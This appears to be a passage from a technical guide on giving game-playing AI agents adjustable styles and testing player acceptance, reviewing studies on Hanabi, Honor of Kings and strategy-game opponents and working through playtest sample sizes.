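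Learned rewards make more sense for qualities that people recognise but can't easily define. Aytemiz and colleagues proposed comparisons for this reason. *Generating Personas for Games with Multimodal Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) also argues that style rewards are considerably harder to design by hand than task rewards. Its method, MultiGAIL, learns style rewards from demonstrations. For each persona, a network estimates how likely an action is to have come from the demonstrations rather than the agent. The reward is a weighted sum of these estimates. Because the agent also receives the weights as an input, a designer can adjust them with sliders after training, even though the reward is learned.

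Hand-written and learned rewards can both miss the designer's intention. The hand-written reward in *Horizon* led to explosions, and a reward model for careful play may learn to favour slowness. Errors are easier to find in a short formula than in a neural network, so a team should write the reward by hand when the game's logs can measure the quality and judges agree that the measure fits the description. It can learn rewards for the remaining qualities from comparisons and use both kinds in Sony's formula. The team needs to rescale the learned rewards first, because Capobianco and colleagues recommend keeping style rewards within bounds so that similar settings lead to similar returns.

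### Asking for more or less

Even with a learned reward, a player may not know what number to choose. Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022), in *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, let people ask for more or less of a named quality instead, such as softer movement or bigger steps. Their more successful version works like this:

1. The builders of the agent put about 200 clips in order for each quality. A model learns to score the strength of each quality from these rankings, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
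2. A reward function learns to favour clips whose scores are close to any requested set of scores. The program creates the labels for this step itself.
3. A user watches the agent and asks for more or less of one or more qualities. The program starts in the middle of the range and halves the remaining range after each answer.

Each answer halves the range, so three or four answers are enough to find the right level among ten distinguishable ones. The researchers tested the method on 20 target behaviours in each of four simulated tasks, counting an attempt as successful if the agent got close enough to the target. They compared it with learning a new reward from comparisons for each target, with a limit of 500 answers.

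| Task | Success, more or less | Answers needed | Success, comparisons | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 100% | 3.8 | 100% | 85 |
| Changing lanes | 95% | 4.0 | 100% | 162 |
| Lifting with a robot arm | 100% | 2.8 | 60% | 160 |
| Moving like a snake | 85% | 4.2 | 5% | – |

The answer counts are averages over successful attempts. When the researchers required the agent to get five to ten times closer to the target, success with the new method fell to between 55% and 80%. The method was also less reliable near the extremes, such as very soft movement, which could frustrate a player who pushes a slider to the end.

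There are no results from human users. A program gave all the answers, judging softness by measurements such as how fast the walker's feet hit the ground. It was given the target from the start, and the target never changed. One wrong answer from a real person could make a simple halving search discard the half of the range that contains the right setting, so a game should let players go back.

The table also leaves out the builders' work. Sorting 200 clips by comparing them in pairs takes at least 1,245 comparisons for each quality, or about 2,500 for the walker's two. The method saves about 81 answers per user on that task, so a full sort would reduce the total work only after about 31 users. Rougher rankings would need fewer comparisons, and Guan (2023) lists reducing the builders' labelling as future work. A studio with thousands of players could justify the effort more easily than a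 designer who wants one guard to be a little stealthier.

In this method, the user's answers change the reward, and the agent then has to adapt to the new reward. For a game, it would be more convenient to feed the scores directly into a style-conditioned policy, which Guan and colleagues describe but did not test. The player could then press "more careful" and see the change within seconds.

### Choosing the controls

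A team can use these findings to decide which settings to offer, first considering who will use them. A designer might want separate controls for how far the agent stays from pits and how long it pauses, while a player probably needs only one control, ranging from "bold" to "careful".

1. List the qualities that people ask to change, and show judges pairs of clips with each quality set low and high. If judges can't tell which is which, leave the control out. Also check whether it changes something else. If the "careful" control mainly makes the agent slower, either fix the reward or call the control "speed".
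2. Decide whether each control sets a weight or a target. Use a target when the quality has a natural unit, such as squares from a pit. Use a weight when the agent should decide how much is sensible in each situation.
3. Train on a slightly wider range than people will be able to choose. Capobianco and colleagues did this in *Gran Turismo*, and they warn that settings are reliable only within the range used in training. Include zero, so that people can turn a style off.
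4. Test the finished agent at evenly spaced settings, and record its style adherence and task performance on every level or against every type of opponent. End the range where adherence stops rising or performance falls below the designer's minimum.
5. Place the marks on the slider so that each one produces a visible change. On the ice, weights of 0.05 and 0.10 both leave the agent fast and 0.20 makes it careful, so those three marks would offer only two styles.
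6. Test combinations of settings, and changes in the middle of a game. In *Horizon*, the agent handled most pairs of a weapon or trap with an elemental effect, although it had hardly ever practised two styles at once. Hide combinations that contradict each other.

The interface should show the loss in performance from a setting next to its control, in terms that mean something in the game. Players won't understand a drop in return from 0.85 to 0.70, but they will understand the same change described as "takes 30 steps instead of 10, but no longer falls". A designer can have the full graph of adherence against performance, while a player may need only a short warning, such as "loses more often to large machines".

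Averages can make a setting look safer than it is. Suppose a melee ally wins 98% of fights with small machines and 40% with large ones. If nine fights in ten are with small machines, its average is 92%, which is little help to a player about to face a large one. The game could show how much a style lowers the win rate against the next opponent, or let the player set a minimum win rate and have the program choose the strongest style that meets it. That would need only the measurements from step 4, with no retraining. Only a test with players can show whether they like an agent more because they can adjust it.

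## Making an agent that players accept, and testing whether they do

Players may reject an agent that judges approve of. In a two-player version of the icy grid that ends once both players have crossed, the careful agent's detour would look sensible in a clip, but its partner would reach the line after 10 steps and then wait another 20 for the agent. Conversely, an agent that walks past a star may look inattentive to a judge, while its partner is glad to get the star.

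Players also want different things from teammates and opponents, since being predictable makes a teammate easy to work with but an opponent easy to beat.

### Teammates and the team's score

*Hanabi* is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They give each other a limited number of hints and try to build five stacks in the right order, for at most 25 points. They can communicate only through hints and moves, so misreading a move can lower their score.

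In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with SmartBot, which follows handwritten rules, and three with Other-Play, which learned through a reinforcement learning method designed for working with unfamiliar partners. Participants didn't know which agent they were playing with, and the researchers balanced the order of the agents.

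Players' scores with the two agents did not differ significantly, but the players clearly preferred SmartBot. They also trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three still gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed.

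Players complained that Other-Play ignored their hints. One said, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Agents of this type can also develop private conventions that a person has no way of guessing, such as using a colour hint to tell the partner to discard the fifth card. The 19 experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than the 10 novices did, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same. If the researchers had tested only novices, they might have missed the problem.

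*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with 241 people and eight agents. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, and the researchers ignored the first game with each. Players then rated each agent on six questions about teamwork. The researchers tested whether measurements that need no human players could predict these ratings. The correlations in the table exclude the agent that moved at random, which would otherwise dominate them.

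| Measurement of the agent | Correlation with players' teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| Score with the human player | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.17 |
| Score with unrelated agents | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of actions | 0.30 |
| How often it discards a card it knows it could play | −0.20 |

A correlation of 0.20 means the team's score accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings, even though participants earned more money for higher scores.

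The other correlations are less reliable than the number of players suggests. Each agent has a single measurement of its play with other agents, which is used for everyone who rated it, so those correlations rest on only seven agents. Three of the seven were trained with off-belief learning. These three had the highest scores for variety of actions and some of the highest ratings, so the correlation between variety and ratings may show only that people liked these three agents, for whatever reason.

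The researchers also estimate that discarding playable cards 1% more often lowers an agent's rating by 9 points out of 35. This extrapolates beyond the data, because no agent except the random one discarded playable cards more than 0.5% of the time.

Better evidence about blunders comes from a button that players could press whenever they found their partner's last move questionable. In 43% of the presses that followed a card played by the agent, the agent had known that the card couldn't be played. Such moves made up only about 1% of moves when the agents played each other. A game team can easily add a button like this to a playtest, and on the ice it would record exactly when a partner loses patience.

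Players in the 2025 study liked the off-belief agents, which are learned, so players in 2021 weren't objecting to learning itself. The 2025 players also gave SmartBot and a version of Other-Play comparable ratings. The paper presents this as agreement with the 2021 study, although players clearly preferred SmartBot in that study. The results may differ because the 2021 group included many experienced players, and only they rated the two agents very differently.

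### Leaving something for the player to do

Players may also dislike a capable partner because it leaves them too little to do. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with a game in which a person and an agent collect points by intercepting moving targets. Each target disappears once either reaches it. One agent, called Ignorant, planned its route as if it were alone. The other four accommodated the player in different ways, such as leaving alone targets the player was already chasing, keeping to another area, or going for targets the player was unlikely to want.

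Participants played with two of the five agents and chose the one they preferred, once with up to five targets on screen and once with up to 15. The agent called Ignorant collected the most points, but participants chose it in 20% of its comparisons with few targets and 23% with many. They chose the most popular agents in about two thirds of the comparisons that included them.

Being considerate lowered the team's score little or not at all. With few targets, teams with Ignorant scored highest, closely followed by teams with a considerate agent called Omit. With many targets, Omit's teams were slightly ahead, though not significantly. Participants chose Omit in 65% and 62% of its comparisons.

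Mayer and colleagues then checked which measurements predicted people's choices. Neither the player's score nor the agent's score had a clear effect on its own. People preferred agents whose scores were close to theirs, and they minded a gap less when they were ahead. When there were few targets, they also avoided agents that often took targets the player was already chasing. A judge watching a recording could easily admire Ignorant for its efficiency, because the judge wouldn't feel the annoyance of choosing a target and losing it.

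In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2024), Gao, Liu and colleagues tried to train this kind of consideration into agents for *Honor of Kings*, Tencent's five-a-side battle game. They first asked 30 experienced players what they wanted from a match. More players named a high personal rating (the "MVP score") than winning. Players also wanted to take part in fights, have highlight moments and collect resources.

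The obvious method is to give the agent extra reward whenever the player achieves one of these goals. In simulation, this produced an agent that trailed after the player for the whole match, and its win rate fell sharply. Players achieve many goals without help, so the agent was getting reward for things it hadn't caused. Gao and colleagues therefore subtract what the player would probably have achieved anyway:

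$$\Delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[G^H \mid s,a\right] - V_0^H(s)$$

Here $G^H$ measures how far the player goes on to achieve their goals after the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$. $V_0^H(s)$ is the amount expected when the player is teamed with the original agent. If a player usually gets five resources from a situation and gets six with the new agent's help, the gain is one. Training encourages only actions with a positive gain, and keeps the agent's original reward for winning. (ALIGN-GAP's calibration also uses the original agent as a baseline, but for style.)

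In the test with people, 15 players from the top 1% and 15 from the top 30% each played 20 matches. Each player had four agents as teammates, either the original ones or the retrained ones, and wasn't told which.

| | Top 1%, original agents | Top 1%, retrained agents | Top 30%, original agents | Top 30%, retrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| Player's MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
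| Player's highlights per match | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Overall preference (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

Both groups preferred the retrained agents by more than a full point, although they won fewer matches with them. One player said the original agents "frequently left me feeling isolated and undervalued". In one match, a retrained agent gave up a monster so the player could take its resources, while an original agent in a similar situation competed for it.

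The fall in the win rate is uncertain. Assuming players had each type of teammate for half of their matches, they won 129 of 300 with the original agents and 115 of 300 with the retrained ones. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in four. But the win rate also dropped slightly in 10,000 simulated matches per agent, so retraining probably does lower it a little. A team can limit the drop by letting the agent help only while its estimate of how well the match is going stays above a threshold. In simulation, a higher threshold led to more wins and less help.

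The instructions may also have inflated the preference. Participants read beforehand that their teammates would help with their individual goals, so they knew what to look for. The researchers also calculated the error margins over matches, although 20 ratings from one player are not independent. The difference is large enough that it would probably remain after correcting for both problems, but its exact size is less certain than it appears in the table.

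### Opponents

*Human-like AI in Strategy Games* (van Ham, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested whether an opponent with a human playstyle is more fun to play against. It used a turn-based game in which each side recruits soldiers and tries to destroy the other's tower. Each participant played three games against the same opponent, which was either scripted or one of two learned ones, and filled in a questionnaire after each game.

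Van Ham described each side's playstyle by how much it attacked, how much it defended and managed resources, and how much it explored. On this measure, the learned opponents were much closer to human players (distances of 0.6 and 0.9) than the scripted one was (3.0). But this distance did not predict how human-like players rated an opponent. Players' ratings depended more on whether the opponent seemed intelligent and fair, which together accounted for about a third of the variation in those ratings.

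The learned opponents engaged players no more than the scripted one did. Players who found an opponent human-like reported slightly more engagement, but perceived human-likeness accounted for only 13% of the variation in engagement. Both ratings came from the same questionnaire, so players who were enjoying the game may simply have rated everything higher.

Only 27 people finished all three games, or about nine per opponent, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Players finished 89% of the first games they started against a learned opponent and 72% of those against the scripted one. This is encouraging for the learned opponents, though the difference just missed significance (p = 0.06). It would be worth testing with more players, since whether people quit is a more direct sign of acceptance than their answers to a questionnaire.

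*Motivating Physical Activity via Competitive Human-Robot Interaction* (Yang, Habibi and colleagues, 2022) compared several styles of one opponent, a robot that fences with a foam bat. The person scores by holding their bat in a target area while the robot tries to block it. From six trained policies, the researchers selected the three whose arm movements differed most in features such as speed, acceleration and smoothness. Sixteen people played five games against a less trained version, then five 20-second games against each of the three.

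Most participants (87.5%) found this kind of game entertaining, but they didn't enjoy any of the three styles significantly more than the others (p = 0.40). Players defending against a bat may not have noticed differences between the styles that a motion tracker would register. The researchers don't report whether players could tell the styles apart. A team should check this by showing judges pairs of clips before it concludes that players don't care about style.

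The players found the less trained version less enjoyable than two of the three styles and easier than all three. But everyone played it first, so they may have been getting used to the game.

In a follow-up, ten of the participants played ten games each against one of the learned styles and against a handwritten rule that moved the robot's bat between the target and the person's bat. Seven of them thought the learned opponent was more intelligent. On average, participants rated both opponents 3.9 out of 5 for enjoyment, and they were about equally willing to use either for exercise. So an opponent can seem smarter without players liking it more, though ten people are too few to rule out a modest difference.

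### What the evidence says about common design choices

The best-supported way to get players to accept an agent, at least as a teammate, is to give them a fair share of the work. Mayer's and Gao's teams used very different games and questioned players in different ways, and both found that people preferred partners that let them contribute, regardless of small differences in score. Nobody appears to have tested whether players want something similar from an opponent, such as one that lets them finish an impressive move.

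The effect of predictability is harder to judge. The players who preferred SmartBot also found it more reliable and easier to understand, but SmartBot and Other-Play differed in many other ways. Mayer's participants reported understanding all five agents about equally well, yet they had strong preferences among them. For opponents, predictability may be a drawback. Van Ham's players tended to find predictable opponents less challenging, less strategic and less adaptive. In the fencing study, four of the ten people called the handwritten opponent repetitive or predictable, but the group enjoyed it as much as the learned one.

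It makes sense for a teammate to avoid private signals and obvious blunders, because players have complained about both. The case for making opponents less predictable is weaker. Van Ham suggests having an opponent change its playstyle between games, as if the player were meeting a different person each time, but hasn't tested it. Yang's team hoped that changing style would stop players from figuring out how the robot played, but they couldn't tell whether it did, because players didn't improve significantly within five games against any one style.

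Many designers try to match an opponent's skill to the player's. The fencing players tended to enjoy a version more when they found it more difficult (a correlation of 0.6), but very few described the games as frustrating or intimidating, so the robot may never have been hard enough to put them off. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2019 study in which people competing with a robot for money were slightly discouraged when it performed very well. Neither study can show which level is best for a given player. To find that level, a team would have to vary the opponent's skill while keeping its style the same.

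An opponent can also seem unfair because it attacks at almost every chance. People in van Ham's game made 78% of the attacks available to them, and the scripted opponent made 91%. Every opponent that a player rated as unfair had attacked more often than the human average. But most opponents that attacked more often than average were rated neutral or better for fairness, so this is only weak evidence. Gao and colleagues slowed their agents' reactions from 193 to 320 milliseconds to match good human players, but didn't compare the two speeds, so their results can't show whether players noticed.

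There is little evidence that human-like movement makes players accept an agent. Milani and colleagues asked judges to identify the human, but did not ask which character they would like to play with. Penalties for jerky turning and hitting walls may still be worth using to remove behaviour that looks broken.

Deliberate mistakes are riskier. None of these studies tested the designers' opinion that an agent should slip up occasionally to seem human, and in *Hanabi*, obvious blunders made people press the button. Mistakes are worse from a teammate than from an opponent, because they can make the player lose instead of giving them an opening.

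The benefit of a style slider is also unproven, because Capobianco and colleagues didn't report whether players enjoy having one. A team could test this by giving half of its players a slider and giving each of the others an agent at a setting chosen by someone in the first group. Both groups then play with the same agents, so any difference in acceptance comes from having the slider.

The argument for telling players that the agent isn't a person is that they shouldn't be deceived about whom they are playing with. This argument applies whether or not disclosure makes players less willing to accept the agent. The *Hanabi* and *Honor of Kings* experiments can't show whether it does, because people in both knew that their partners were programs, though not which programs. Players who believe they have a human partner may be more patient with it, so testers should get the same information about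 the agent as players of the finished game.

### A test for the careful agent

None of these studies asked the same people to watch an agent and then play with it, so a team can't assume that approval from judges will carry over. For the two-player icy grid, it could test both in this order:

1. Choose the comparison. The careful agent needs a rival, such as the fast agent or the partner that the game already has. The two should differ in as little as possible apart from style. If one also falls into pits more often, the test can't show whether players objected to its caution or its falls.
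2. Check both agents from the logs, on grids that played no part in training. There is no point in recruiting players for an agent that gets stuck.
3. Show clips to new judges who supplied none of the training labels. The reward model may have learned the original judges' quirks, and those judges would then approve of the result. Use the same question sheet as before.
4. Recruit players and assign the order at random, so that half start with each agent. Call the agents by neutral names, such as "Blue" and "Green", and swap the names for half of the players. The instructions shouldn't mention caution, or players will look for it.
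5. Begin with a practice game that doesn't count. Then have each player play several games with both agents, on the same set of grids.
6. Repeat this in at least two more sessions on different days. A partner that seems charmingly careful in the first game may be tiresome by the twentieth.
7. At the end of the last session, ask which agent the player would rather have as a partner. Ask only then how careful each one seemed, so that the question about style doesn't influence the choice.
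8. Offer one more game, with no extra pay, and let the player pick the partner or leave.

The repeated sessions are a precaution. The *Hanabi* players had three or four games with each agent and van Ham's players had three in all, which is too few to show whether a preference lasts. The fencing study gives one reason to expect preferences to change. Its players didn't improve significantly over five 20-second games but did over ten, and they improved faster against the handwritten rule. Players may find an opponent much less fun after they have figured it out.

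The team should report three results separately, because a single combined score could hide a failure in one of them.

| Result | What to record for the careful agent |
|---|---|
| Performance | Share of games in which both players cross, number of steps, falls |
| Style adherence | Distance from pits where the route allows a choice, and how often the new judges call it the more careful agent |
| Acceptance | The final choice of partner, whether players take the extra game and with whom, how many quit early |

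A questionnaire can help explain the choice. The *Hanabi* studies asked about trust, understanding and teamwork, and a development team can reuse those questions. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) offers two tested sets of questions, one on how cooperative a partner seems and one on the sense of being a team. They were developed with data from 409 participants in three studies. In one of those studies, 94 people played *Hanabi* with two agents and with another person. Including a human partner is useful if the development team can manage it, because the human's ratings show whether an agent's ratings are low by comparison.

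### How many players the test needs

Suppose the team wants to know whether players prefer the careful agent to the fast one. If they had no preference, each agent would get 50% of the choices. If the true share for the careful agent is $p$, the approximate number of players needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of announcing a preference in either direction when there is none. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a preference of size $p$ if it exists. For a 60% preference, this is

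$$n = \left(\frac{0.98 + 0.41}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 194$$

The careful agent then needs at least 111 of the 194 choices for the team to conclude that players prefer it. The number of players depends heavily on how strong a preference the team wants to detect:

| True share who prefer the careful agent | Players needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 75% | 29 |

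With 29 players, the number in the first *Hanabi* study, a test that asks each player to choose between two agents would reliably detect a preference only if 75% or more of players favored the same agent. A small studio can still run a test of that size to check whether players strongly dislike an agent. But if 16 of the 29 choose the careful agent, the studio has learned very little, and it shouldn't report that players like both agents equally.

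These figures assume that each player makes one choice that doesn't depend on anyone else's. Asking 20 people to choose ten times each gives 200 choices, but a person who likes the careful agent will mostly keep choosing it. If two choices by the same person have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 choices are worth only about 36 independent ones:

$$\frac{200}{1 + 9 \times 0.5} \approx 36$$

The extra games still help each player form a settled opinion, which is why the choice comes after the last session.

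The team also has to allow for people who leave. In van Ham's study, 54 people started the first game and 27 finished all three. With the same dropout rate, the team would need 388 people at the start to have 194 at the end. It should record which agent each person who left was playing with at the time, because the people who disliked an agent most may be the ones who leave before the final question. One solution is to analyse the results twice, once without these players and once counting each departure as a choice against the agent that player had at the time. If the two results differ, the team can't draw a firm conclusion from the choices alone.

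### Three possible results and what to change

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, the team has tested three versions of the careful agent against the fast one, with 194 new players each time.

| Version | Steps at least two squares from a pit, where possible | How often judges call it more careful | Players who choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful but unpopular | 95% | 88% | 70 (36%) |
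| Popular but not careful | 60% | 52% | 125 (64%) |
| Popular with one group | 95% | 88% | 97 (50%) |

The unpopular version does what the designer asked, so collecting more comparisons of caution would not help. The team should look at when players became impatient. If they mostly complained about waiting at the line, the agent could keep its distance from the pits but move faster on open ice, or the level could give the waiting player something to do. If they minded the detours themselves, the designer could ask for one square of distance instead of two. If players don't want a careful partner in any form, the designer could use the style for a different character, such as an opponent or somebody in the background. New players should test each new version, because the earlier testers have already formed an opinion of the agent.

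Players like the popular version that isn't careful for something other than the requested style. The judges can hardly distinguish it from the fast agent, so the reward model or the style weight has probably failed. The team should save this version before changing anything, then compare its logs with the fast agent's. Perhaps it leaves stars for its partner, as the retrained agents in *Honor of Kings* left resources. The designer can keep that behaviour and drop the word "careful" from the description. If the story requires a careful character, the team should correct the style reward, keep a separate reward for leaving stars, and test whether players still like the result.

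The even overall split in the third version could come from two groups with strong, opposite preferences rather than from indifference. Suppose half of the players are new to the game, and 78 of these 97 newcomers chose the careful agent, compared with 19 of the 97 experienced players. The team could then offer both agents, or one agent with a style setting, and start newcomers with the careful style. It should then check whether players keep the style they start with or switch.

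The team should decide which groups to compare before it sees the results. If it looks at age, experience, platform and favourite genre afterwards, one of them is likely to show a difference by chance. Experience is a sensible choice because it strongly affected how people rated Other-Play. With 97 players in each of two groups, the test can reliably detect a preference of about 64% within a group. Detecting 60% in both requires 194 players in each.
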